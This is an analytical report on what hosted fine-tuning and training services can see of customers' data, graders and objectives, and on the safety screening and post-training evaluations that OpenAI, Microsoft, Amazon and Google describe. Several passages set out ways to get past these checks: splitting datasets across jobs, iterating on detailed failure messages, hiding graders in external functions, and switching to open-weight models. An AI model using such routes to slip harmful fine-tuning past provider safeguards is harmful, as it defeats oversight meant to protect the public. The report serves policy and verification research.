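# Hosted fine-tuning services and what their providers can see of training data and objectives

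## Fine-tuning, hosted services and the case for watching them

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A law firm might use it to make a general model draft in the firm's style, and a hospital might use it to improve how a model handles clinical notes. Many customers use a hosted fine-tuning service, which runs the training on its own machines after the customer submits data and settings. The provider therefore receives the training data and some description of the goal. A company that only rents out processors receives almost none of this. People who want to check whether developers obey rules on AI, including possible rules against adapting civilian models for military use, have looked mostly at processors and the computation they perform. Hosted services might give them another way to check.

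### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function returns. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from a company that sells model training, the leading models have over a trillion parameters, learned from tens of trillions of tokens. In training, a program shows the model some text, measures how far its predictions were from the text that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Pre-training, the first and usually by far the largest round of training, gives the model its general abilities.

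Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and continue training it. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or train it elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to every user, while a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced open-weight models lag the proprietary frontier by only several months.

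Fine-tuning continues the pre-training procedure on a far smaller, more specialized dataset. It usually has a modest effect on general ability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe the accepted view that it mostly adjusts what a model can already do, though it can matter a good deal on narrow tasks. They note that many people therefore see no pressing need to monitor it. The concern is about those narrow tasks and the model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) identifies two ways that someone who modifies another company's model can raise its risks. They can improve its capabilities or damage the safety features that the original developer built in. Either can happen by accident. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, benign datasets have weakened models' safety training.

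A model's finished weights reveal little about what it was taught during fine-tuning. Snowflake's *Fine-Tuning Has Changed*, a guide from a data-software vendor, acknowledges that information stored by changing the weights is difficult to inspect or to trace to particular records. An outsider would learn more from the training data, whose form depends on the kind of fine-tuning.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

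In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example inputs, each paired with the output the model should give. Training raises the probability of each token in the desired output, given the input and the tokens before it. A retailer that wants to sort its customer mail might pair the message "The screen was cracked when I opened the box" with the output "damaged goods", along with a few hundred similar pairs. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at only ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

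Preference fine-tuning suits cases where several answers are acceptable and one is better. The customer supplies a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Training then makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In the sample record from OpenAI's *Direct Preference Optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer is a forecast of morning cloud, a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The rejected answer is only that it is not particularly cold. Both could be true, so the pair trains the model to be specific. A setting between 0 and 2 controls how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour.

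In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or model that scores outputs and thereby defines the training objective. For each prompt, the service has the model write several answers, grades them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a fictional company that wants a model to fill in security questionnaires. One training prompt asks whether the company has a dedicated security team, and its record includes the reference verdict "yes" and a one-sentence explanation. Half the score depends on whether the model returns the same verdict. The other half comes from a second model, which compares the answer's explanation with the reference explanation and the company's security policy. The model must already get a task right some of the time, because otherwise there are no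 correct answers to reward.

A provider learns different things from each of these formats. Supervised data shows the behaviour the customer wants, but the provider has to infer the purpose. A file of aerial photographs with the lorries marked could come from a logistics firm or an army. Preference data also shows what the customer wants less of. A grader comes closest to a written statement of the goal, and in OpenAI's example its instructions contain the full text of the fictional company's security policy. But even a grader only defines a good output, and may not reveal what the customer will do with the model.

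One fine-tuning method makes the result much easier to copy and take elsewhere. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, now called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in OpenAI's GPT-3, a full update contains about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 contain about 98,000 together. Applying LoRA at that rank to some of GPT-3's matrices shrank the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines, which sells LoRA training and so has an interest in the result, found that LoRA matched full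 fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but fell behind once the dataset outgrew the adapter's capacity. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, showed that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. An adapter works only with its base model, but if that model is open-weight, anyone who receives the adapter, which can be small enough to email, can assemble the fine-tuned model on their own machine.

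### Three ways to get a model fine-tuned

A customer can submit data to a hosted service, use a low-level training service, or rent GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs. These options differ in how they divide the data, code and weights between the customer and the provider.

| Route | Training data | Training code | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Provider receives the whole dataset | Provider's own; customer chooses settings and, in reinforcement fine-tuning, supplies the grader | Provider holds them; with a closed model the customer gets access only |
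| Low-level training service | Customer holds the dataset and sends it in pieces as training proceeds | Customer writes and runs the training loop; provider executes each computing step | Provider holds them during training; customer can download them |
| Raw GPU rental | Customer holds it, on machines the provider owns | Customer controls all the software | Customer holds them |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a typical hosted one, although the company is now winding it down. The customer uploads a file with one example per line, names a base model and picks a method. OpenAI runs the training and returns an identifier that the customer uses to send prompts to the new model. The weights never leave OpenAI, so the customer has little control over the result. For example, OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1 and every model fine-tuned from it to shut down on January 14, 2027. Developers of closed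 models have reason to keep the tuned weights, since handing them over would mean handing over the model. The weights of an open-weight base are already public, so a hosted service can release the tuned weights without giving up a secret.

A low-level training service runs the computing infrastructure and leaves the training method to the customer. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU and calls a few functions. One sends a batch of data with a loss function (the formula for the error that training should reduce) and has the service calculate how each trainable weight should change. Another applies the change, a third generates text from the current model, and others save the state. The service trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models, from about a billion parameters to more than a trillion, and the customer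 can download the result and run it elsewhere. Baseten, another infrastructure company, offers almost the same set of calls and also lets customers download saved versions. The provider processes everything the model learns from, but the customer sends it in batches and doesn't have to provide a complete dataset or describe the project.

Raw GPU rental gives the customer only a machine. The customer downloads an open-weight model, installs training software and copies in the data. Closed models can't be fine-tuned this way, because their developers don't release the weights. The customer has more control but also more work. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* lists memory management, distributed training and recovery from faults among the tasks, and attributes most of the engineering difficulty to them. The provider needs to know how many GPUs the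 customer rented and for how long, but it doesn't need any of the customer's files.

### Why compute-based monitoring tends to miss fine-tuning

Compute-based monitoring means detecting AI development by tracking the processors and computation it uses. It suits training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips for long periods. Fine-tuning can use so little computation that it is hard to tell apart from ordinary chip rentals.

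Fine-tuning can take far less compute than training a frontier model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples to improve its mathematical and scientific reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 H100-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train, and in mid-2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. That is roughly 35 million times as many H100-hours as the *s1* run. Epoch's estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch cautions that the uncertainty is large, but a tenfold error would still leave a ratio in the millions.

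Not all fine-tuning is this light, though a 32-billion-parameter medical model in *m1* (2025) still took only a few hours on 16 H100s. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three older model families for which fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original training compute, and a tenth of a frontier run would be easy to notice. Compute-based monitoring can therefore catch heavy fine-tuning, but it has little chance of catching runs like s1.

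Legal thresholds also miss small fine-tuning runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). An H100 performs at most about 10^15 of these per second in the number format common in training, so the s1 run cannot have used much more than 2.5 × 10^19, about 400,000 times less than the threshold. It adds almost nothing to the base model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the American threshold of the time, in an executive order since revoked, counted fine-tuning at all. They recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. That would close a loophole for developers who pass a threshold in stages, but it would still exclude a run as small as s1.

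*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips may be hard to exempt from monitoring, because developers could link them for one large run. A job that uses sixteen chips for half an hour would be much harder to detect. Even a complete record of every rented GPU would not show what the GPUs were used for. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), coarse information on computing can expose an implausible story, such as an AI company's claim to spend a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations, but rules against specific types of development need finer-grained methods.

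In s1, the revealing information was in the dataset. The base model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. After training on 1,000 carefully selected examples, it solved 15, or 17 when made to reason for longer before answering. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead picked 1,000 examples at random from the same pool, the model did far worse on that test, and training on the whole pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the careful selection. Measurements of processor use would have been much the same for the selected and random sets, but someone who could read both files would at least have had a chance of telling them apart.

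### The argument in five premises

That is the attraction of hosted services, and the argument for using them as an observation point needs five things to be true.

1. The provider can read the training data and the objective. The services' technical documents bear on this, since they set out what a customer must submit and in what format. They establish what reaches the provider's machines. Whether a reader could make sense of it is a further matter, because a customer might encode or disguise the data.

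2. The provider is permitted to inspect what it receives, and does. Contracts and privacy terms bear on permission. Evidence of practice comes from providers' accounts of data screening, which checks a dataset for prohibited content before training starts, and of post-training evaluation, which tests the tuned model before the customer may use it. OpenAI, for one, describes checks of both kinds. Such accounts come from the party with most reason to make them sound thorough.

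3. Inspection separates prohibited work from permitted work. Here the relevant evidence is experimental: researchers submit datasets they have designed to be harmful and count how many pass. The count of harmless jobs that a check wrongly stops matters just as much. Suppose one job in 10,000 breaks a rule and a check catches every such job but also flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

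4. Enough fine-tuning passes through such services. Coverage is the share of all fine-tuning that passes through services able to inspect it. Usage counts and surveys of developers bear on it, and the hard part is the denominator, since someone who trains on a private machine has no reason to report it.

5. Customers whom a service refuses cannot cheaply go elsewhere. Displacement is their movement to another service, or to their own machines, when one service inspects or refuses them. Prices show what the move costs in money, and known cases of fine-tuning outside hosted services show who has managed it. Skill and access to a good base model are part of the cost too, and a price list leaves them out.

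Moderate weaknesses in the premises add up. If half of all fine-tuning went through services that inspect jobs, and inspection caught half of the prohibited jobs there, three quarters of all prohibited jobs would still go through. Even that assumes that prohibited jobs are distributed like other fine-tuning and that no one who is refused tries again. The first assumption is probably wrong, because customers with something to hide will prefer the route with the least inspection. Average coverage therefore overstates how much prohibited work is inspected, and stricter checks on hosted services give these customers more reason to leave.

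The last two premises look much more likely to hold for a closed model, because without stealing the weights, people can fine-tune it only through its developer or a service the developer has authorised. But a customer with a prohibited purpose rarely needs one particular model. If an open-weight model several months behind is good enough, controlling the closed model only shifts the work to the open one.

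How much of this matters depends on the rule. A regulator who wants to stop careless companies from removing safeguards could accept a good deal of leakage, since they tend to use whatever service is convenient. A ban on converting models to military use has to work against armed forces and their contractors, who can afford their own GPUs and have a reason to use them.

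## What OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google say they receive and check

The first two premises are that a provider can read the training data and the objective, and that it looks at them. The main public evidence on both is the manuals that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish for their fine-tuning services. The manuals are reliable about what a job contains, because developers write software to the published format and their jobs would fail if it were wrong. They are less reliable about safety checks. Customers see an error message when a service rejects their file, so a company could not easily invent a check that blocks files. But the manuals don't show how often the check runs or how much it misses.

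### What a job contains

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the same inputs for a supervised job as OpenAI requires, plus a choice of price tier, and lets the customer add a label of up to 18 characters to the new model's name. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has the customer specify a Gemini model and the storage address of a dataset, and most other settings can be left at their defaults. Google's form also has a field for describing the job, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists as optional. None of the three companies asks on its form what the finished model is for, though they may ask when a customer opens an account.

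Training data usually reveal a good deal about what a customer intends the model to do. OpenAI advises customers to make their training prompts and outputs as close as possible to those they expect in their application. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* says training examples should match real traffic in both format and instructions. Microsoft recommends putting the instructions that worked best into every example, and warns that a model may perform worse if it later runs under a different system message (the standing instruction at the head of a conversation). In Microsoft's sample file, the system message describes a factual but sarcastic chatbot called Clippy. A system message for a tool that selects targets would probably describe its purpose just as plainly. A customer who wanted to hide that purpose could write a vaguer message, though the model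 might then perform somewhat worse.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, fine-tunes models through its Bedrock service. The customer keeps the dataset in its own AWS storage. According to AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the customer creates a role, a set of permissions that lets Bedrock list and download the training files and write results to another location. If the customer has encrypted the files, the role also needs permission to decrypt them. The customer can restrict the role to a single folder and keep the traffic off the public internet, but Bedrock still receives a copy it can process.

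Google's software examines each example before training on it. Google Cloud's reference manual for its Python library describes a record that accompanies every supervised job. The record contains the number of examples, characters and tokens, some sample user messages, and the number of examples the service dropped. For some of the dropped examples, it also gives the position in the file and the reason. The reasons Google lists are technical, such as too many tokens or an invalid image. A content check could use the same mechanism to reject an example and tell the customer why.

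A single file can still leave out much of the project. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all let customers start from a model that an earlier job produced, so someone could split a revealing dataset into several less revealing ones and train on them in separate jobs. For open-weight models, Google Cloud also accepts a customer's own weights if the customer names the base model they came from. Google then sees only the last stage of training.

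The four companies differ much more in the checks they describe than in the data they receive.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon (Bedrock) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer uploads a file | Customer uploads a file | Service reads a file from the customer's storage on AWS | Service reads a file from the customer's storage on Google Cloud |
| Grader | Customer submits it with the job | Customer sets up a string-match, model-based or Python grader | Customer gives the address of its own function, or for some models writes instructions for a judge model | In Google's sample job, customer gives the address of its own program |
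| Check before training | Automated screening of files | Automated screening for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm | No published statement found | Technical checks; no published statement of content screening found |
| Check after training | Tests in 13 safety categories; failure blocks deployment | Simulated conversations, same four categories; failure blocks deployment | Automated tests against other developers' licence terms; method not described | Optional evaluation with the customer's own metrics; no published statement of a safety test found |
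| Check in use | Not described in the fine-tuning guides | Content filters, which approved customers can modify | Classifiers may run on inputs and outputs | Classifiers and output filters |

### OpenAI's two checks

OpenAI screens a dataset when the customer starts a job with it, not when the customer uploads it. In its guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI says it screens both the training and test files automatically, for product safety. Larger files take longer, but once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting. The guide doesn't specify what the screening looks for.

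The error message is a little more informative. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes it in full. It says the moderation system blocked the file because it held "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or because it was an attempt to produce outputs that violate them. The first reason implies that the system counts bad examples and allows some. The second could mean that it also assesses what the file as a whole would teach, which would matter for a dataset in which no single example looks objectionable. The customer can't tell from the message which reason applied.

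After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. Most cover hate, threats, sexual content, self-harm, violence, or instructions for illegal acts. Four categories (advice, propaganda, and two grades of sensitive data) are defined by reference to OpenAI's own policies, so an outsider can't tell exactly what they cover. Each category has a pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. It suggests that customers use the results to decide what to retrain. The results can help a company that has accidentally damaged its model's safeguards, but they are equally useful to someone trying to get a harmful model past the tests.

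The developer's post *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* (2026) includes a job log from February 2026 that shows the second check running on a supervised job for GPT-4.1 mini. Training took 47 minutes. The service then created the model and began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies. A test labelled refusals_v3 hit an internal error, the service tried it twice more, and the job failed. The log records no violation. In this case, OpenAI withheld a model because it couldn't finish testing it, which is stricter than anything it promises in the manual. The label suggests that the test checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, though OpenAI doesn't explain it.

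Customers can also pause a reinforcement job and use the partly trained model. OpenAI runs its normal safety screening on that snapshot before the customer can use it. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the final test by pausing the job just before it ends.

### One dataset through Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft publishes the most detailed procedure of the four, in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. An invented case shows how it works. A defence contractor wants GPT-4o to turn scouts' radio messages into a table of vehicle types, headings and positions. It writes 1,000 examples, each pairing a message with the table the model should return. In 40 of the messages, a scout describes dead and wounded soldiers.

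The contractor uploads the file. The service checks that the file has the right format and encoding and is under 512 megabytes. While importing the data, it automatically screens the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Microsoft sets the severity level at which an example counts as harmful, and customers can't change it. Suppose the casualty reports exceed this level. The job fails before training starts, and the service tells the contractor that violence was the reason, asks for a corrected file and charges nothing. The contractor deletes the 40 messages and submits the other 960.

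This time the file passes and the service trains the model. Before the contractor can use it, Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the model and measures how often its replies contain harmful content in the same four categories. Microsoft says it tests its base models the same way. If the rate in any category is too high, the contractor gets another message, again pays nothing, and has to revise the data. Otherwise, the contractor can deploy the model. Microsoft keeps only the pass-or-fail result, so someone who later asked why the model had passed would find little information.

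A model that fills in tables of vehicles would very likely pass. The procedure caught some descriptions of injuries but had no step for asking about the purpose. Microsoft designed these checks to keep abusive content out of its models, and they may well do that. They weren't designed to enforce a rule against military adaptation, and OpenAI's 13 categories don't mention military use either. The existing checks show that a provider can stop a job before training and withhold a model afterwards, but to enforce such a rule, a regulator would need a different test at those two points.

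The checks can also block data that a customer needs for a legitimate purpose. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed with the message "violence (70)", followed by a space for the numbers of the offending lines. Her organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples. Microsoft had already allowed it to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover the training check. Software has to be trained on threats to recognise them, and a check that looks only at the content has trouble telling such a project from one meant to produce threats.

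Microsoft's safety page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Its newer how-to guide lists many more models, including the GPT-4.1 family, a private preview of GPT-5 and four open-weight models. In the guide, Microsoft says that a paused job produces a deployable model only after safety evaluations are complete, and that only jobs on OpenAI's models can be paused. So the evaluations also apply to newer OpenAI models in some form. It is unclear from the guide whether the four categories and the thresholds are unchanged, or whether the open-weight models are checked.

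The detailed error messages and free retries also make it fairly easy to find the limits. A customer could submit a file, read which category it failed, change some examples and try again. Microsoft could notice a long series of failures from one account, but it doesn't say on its safety page that it looks for them.

### No published screening of datasets at Amazon or Google

Neither Amazon nor Google appears to say publicly that it screens the content of tuning datasets.

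Amazon's closest equivalent is a policy on misuse of its models. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it uses classifiers to find harmful content in user inputs and model outputs, and that it may run them on models fine-tuned through Bedrock. The consequences it describes fit someone using a finished model. For example, if AWS detects an apparent image of child sexual abuse in an input, it blocks that request and returns an error. "User inputs" could include a training file, but only at a stretch. AWS also says only that it "may" run the classifiers on fine-tuned models, which doesn't commit it to doing so.

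On the same page, AWS warns that it may bill customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if automated tests find that a model's responses are inconsistent with a third-party developer's licence terms or policies. So it evidently tests some models after training and fails some of them, but it doesn't describe the tests or name the developers. The warning doesn't apply to Amazon's own models. For customised versions of those, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes the same classifiers for models in use and doesn't cover training data.

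Google's guides explain how to prepare a dataset, start a job and collect the result without mentioning a safety check. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation after supervised training and lets the customer choose what to measure. Its sample code measures fluency. Google Cloud's specification for the job record includes fields for errors, data statistics and evaluation results, but none for a safety verdict. The service automatically deploys the tuned model after a successful reinforcement job, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

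Amazon and Google could run checks that they don't publish. But if either regularly rejected datasets because of their content, it would have to tell customers why their jobs had failed, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, and its documentation would probably mention this. Amazon and Google therefore probably don't routinely reject datasets over their content. They could still scan datasets and alert staff while letting jobs proceed, which they wouldn't have to explain to customers. Whether they inspect the data at all is unknown. Either way, a customer whom Microsoft refuses could try another large hosted service before going to the trouble of renting processors.

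Google's published safety measures apply when someone uses a model. Google has fixed protections against child sexual abuse material and the reproduction of copyrighted text. Customers can set how strictly Google Cloud filters the model's answers for hate, harassment, and sexual or dangerous content. Google Cloud also runs classifiers to detect abuse and may log suspicious prompts, unless the customer has an exemption. It can suspend customers who don't resolve the abuse.

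Monitoring a model in use could reveal things that its training file doesn't. When the provider keeps the weights, every later prompt passes through its machines. A dataset of vehicle tables is ambiguous, but messages arriving from a front line every few minutes would make the model's purpose much clearer. The classifiers at Amazon and Google look for harmful content, so they would not necessarily flag such messages, and they cannot check prompts once a customer has moved an open-weight model elsewhere.

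### Rejected files and undisclosed thresholds

OpenAI offers developers a public moderation tool that scores text for several kinds of harmful content. Some developers have tested their files with it in advance and had them rejected anyway. The developer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran every example through the tool and reported no flagged examples in one part of the post and hardly any in another, but OpenAI's service rejected the file as unsafe. The developer in *Fine-tuning blocked* set the tool to flag anything that scored above 0.001, and it still flagged nothing. OpenAI's service accepted that file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models.

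A third case concerns the test after training. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reran an old job with the same dataset, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The first model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but the second failed. The dataset seems harmless, as it paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. That sounds more like a fault than a deliberate tightening of the tests, although a borderline model might also pass one test and fail the next by chance.

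These reports are weak evidence. Nobody else has seen the files, and the developers had reason to judge their own files favorably. People post when a service refuses them, so the threads can't show what share of harmless jobs fail. Somebody whose harmful file got through would keep quiet. The mismatch with the public tool could also have an innocent explanation, since the developers tested their examples one at a time and OpenAI may judge the file as a whole.

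Still, the reports suggest that the public tool isn't a good guide to the private check, and that the private check changes over time and differs between models. Secret thresholds are harder to game, but an outside body couldn't interpret a pass without knowing which version of the check had run and how strict it was at the time.

### Who sees the grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning, how much a provider learns about the customer's goal depends largely on whether it receives the grader. OpenAI receives the whole grader in the job request. In the security-questionnaire example, the request contains a five-step scoring scale, from completely incorrect to fully aligned with the company's policy, and several sample answers with their scores. If the customer wants a model that can use software tools, each training example has to include the tools available to it, and the grader can reward particular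 uses of them. The tool list might reveal a lot about the model's purpose, because a function that books freight is easy to tell from one that assigns aircraft to targets unless the customer renames them.

At each validation step, OpenAI's service also stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores together, so that the customer can follow the model's progress. Someone at OpenAI with permission to look could read the objective in words and see how the model's answers improved during training.

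Microsoft's service works similarly. On its developer blog, Microsoft (2026) tells customers that the grader "determines what the model optimizes for" and recommends using the simplest kind that works, such as an exact comparison of two strings. It also offers graders that use another model or Python code. A reviewer could read the code, though it takes longer to understand than a page of instructions. GinaLee (2025) announced the Python grader for Microsoft, along with automatic evaluations at every checkpoint of a reinforcement job.

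Amazon customers can keep their grader's code private. The customer writes a scoring program, which AWS calls a reward function, and runs it in its own account on Lambda, an AWS service for small programs that start on request. The fine-tuning job needs only the function's address, which is the single setting listed in AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* and can be at most 512 characters long. The customer must also grant extra permissions because reinforcement jobs execute a reward function, according to AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models*. Permission to run the function doesn't have to include permission to read its code.

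According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, Bedrock sends the reward function a list of records. Each record contains an identifier, the conversation, including the model's latest answer, and any metadata the customer attached, such as a reference answer. The function returns an overall score and a list of named sub-scores for each record, but not the reasons for them. In AWS's example, the overall score is 0.85, with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.8 for policy compliance.

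A secretive customer could reveal even less. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* describes the same arrangement and says that the function can call external services. The code on Lambda could therefore be a few lines that forward each answer to a server outside Amazon and return a number. The reference answers could also stay outside Amazon, because the function could look them up using a label like "sample-001", which appears in the metadata in AWS's example. If the customer keeps the full scoring code on Lambda, it sits on Amazon's machines, where permissions and contract terms protect it from Amazon.

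Amazon does receive the objective in words when the customer chooses another option for its Nova models, which is to have a model act as judge. The customer picks the judge model and writes its instructions and scoring guidelines in the AWS console, which turns them into a Lambda function. Many ordinary customers may prefer this because it is easier than writing code, but someone with a prohibited purpose has a reason to write the code instead.

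Google also lets customers run their own scoring programs. In the sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, the reward setting contains a name and the address of a program on Cloud Run, Google's service for running customers' software. The request doesn't include the scoring code. Google Cloud also mentions function-based rewards and rewards from a language model, and for those Google may receive more than a name and an address.

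A provider that never sees the grader can still use the scores to infer what it rewards. Google's sample settings have the model write 16 answers to each prompt and go through the dataset 15 times, so 1,000 prompts produce 240,000 scored answers. If answers that disable more vehicles consistently score higher, a reviewer who compared the best with the worst would soon notice. But someone would have to make that comparison or build software to do it, and none of the four companies describes doing so in its fine-tuning guides. Reading a submitted grader is far less work. A rule that treated graders as statements of purpose would therefore have to require customers to submit them. OpenAI's service already requires this, but OpenAI is closing it.

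## Training services where the customer writes the training code

With a low-level training service, the customer's own program scores the outputs, so the customer doesn't have to submit a grader. The program also selects the training examples and controls when training stops. Thinking Machines publishes enough about its service, Tinker, to show exactly what the provider receives at each step.

### What passes between the customer and Tinker

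According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, the customer's script starts a run by naming a base model, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and setting the rank of the LoRA adapter, which is 32 by default. The script then repeats three calls: `sample` generates text from the current model, `forward_backward` has the provider compute the gradients (how each trainable weight should change), and `optim_step` applies the changes. Reinforcement learning uses all three calls, while supervised training doesn't need `sample`.

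| Call | What the customer's script sends | What the provider returns |
|---|---|---|
| `sample` | Tokens of the prompt, number of answers, maximum length, temperature (how much the answers vary) | Tokens of each answer and, optionally, the probability the model gave each one |
| `forward_backward`, supervised | Tokens of each example, a weight for each token, name of the loss function | Probability of each token, total loss |
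| `forward_backward`, reinforcement | Tokens of each answer, their probabilities when the model wrote them, a positive or negative weight for each token, name of the loss function | Current probability of each token |
| `optim_step` | Learning rate (how large a change to make) and a few related settings | Confirmation |
| Saving calls | A label for the saved version | An address for the saved version |

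None of these inputs describes the project. The label comes closest, but the customer can choose any label, and Thinking Machines suggests ones like "0000" and "step_1000".

The script sends text as numbers, one for each token. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the question "What is the longest-lived rodent species?" becomes nine numbers, beginning with 3838, 374 and 279. The provider can still read the text, because the service itself gives the customer the tokenizer, the software that converts text to these numbers and back.

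In supervised training, the provider receives much the same content as OpenAI would in an uploaded file, but in batches. The customer's script gives each prompt token a weight of 0 and each token the model should learn to produce a weight of 1, which shows the provider what output the customer wants. Thinking Machines' introductory exercise teaches a model to translate English into Pig Latin. Its batch contains seven pairs, such as "banana split" and "anana-bay plit-say", and anyone who decoded it would immediately understand the task. To see all of a larger dataset, the provider would have to store the batches and combine them.

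The customer's tests can reveal less to the provider. In an example test in the documentation, a script running on the customer's computer sends each question to the model through `sample` and compares the reply with the correct answer. The provider receives the questions and generates the replies, but doesn't receive the correct answers or the final score.

### One reinforcement step in numbers

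In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer can keep much more of the objective to itself. Suppose an insurer wants a model to estimate repair costs from descriptions of damaged cars. The insurer has thousands of old claims and knows what it paid for each. Its script sends one description through `sample` and requests four answers, which the provider's GPUs generate and return as tokens.

The script then compares each estimate with the insurer's record of what it paid for this repair, $1,950. It gives a reward of 1 to any estimate within 20% of that sum and 0 to the rest. It then subtracts the average reward of the four answers, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, from each reward. Thinking Machines' example code does the same with each group of answers to one problem. Without the subtraction, the two bad answers would have a weight of 0, and training would do nothing to make them less likely.

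| Answer | Reward, on the insurer's computer | Weight sent to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1,800 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B: $4,500 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C: $600 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D: $2,100 | 1 | +0.5 |

The script now calls `forward_backward`. It sends the tokens of all four answers and attaches +0.5 to each token of A and D and −0.5 to each token of B and C. The provider's software tries to increase the sum, over all these tokens, of

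(p / q) × weight,

where q is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote the answer and p is the probability it gives the token now. At the start, p and q are almost equal, so a token in answer A contributes about 0.5. If an update raises that token's probability from 0.20 to 0.22, the ratio becomes 1.1 and the contribution 0.55. If the update also lowers the probability of a token in answer B from 0.20 to 0.18, that token's contribution goes from −0.5 to −0.45. Both changes increase the sum. The script calls `optim_step`, the provider changes the adapter's weights in roughly that direction, and the next step begins.

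The provider can tell that the customer favoured A and D. It doesn't receive the $1,950 or the 20% rule, because the calculation doesn't need them. A quite different rule could have produced the same weights. For example, the insurer might have rewarded sums that past claimants accepted without argument, which would train the model to do something other than estimate costs.

Subtracting the average also removes some information, since rewards of 10, 9, 9 and 10 would produce the same four weights. If all four answers earned the same reward, every weight would be zero, and the example code can drop such a group before sending anything. The provider would still have generated those answers, but it couldn't tell whether the insurer's script had scored them all as right or all as wrong.

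Customers often combine several criteria in one reward. In a Thinking Machines exercise on school mathematics, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and bad formatting subtracts 0.1. If four answers had rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and −0.1, the provider would receive them with weights of 0.55, 0.45, −0.45 and −0.55. An analyst might guess from the small gaps that there was a minor second criterion, but would have to work out what it was from the answers. Amazon's service, by contrast, receives named sub-scores.

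The insurer is using the service in the ordinary way and has done nothing evasive. Computing a reward may require a private database or tests of code the model wrote, and it is natural to do that work on the customer's computer. The training formula needs only the resulting numbers.

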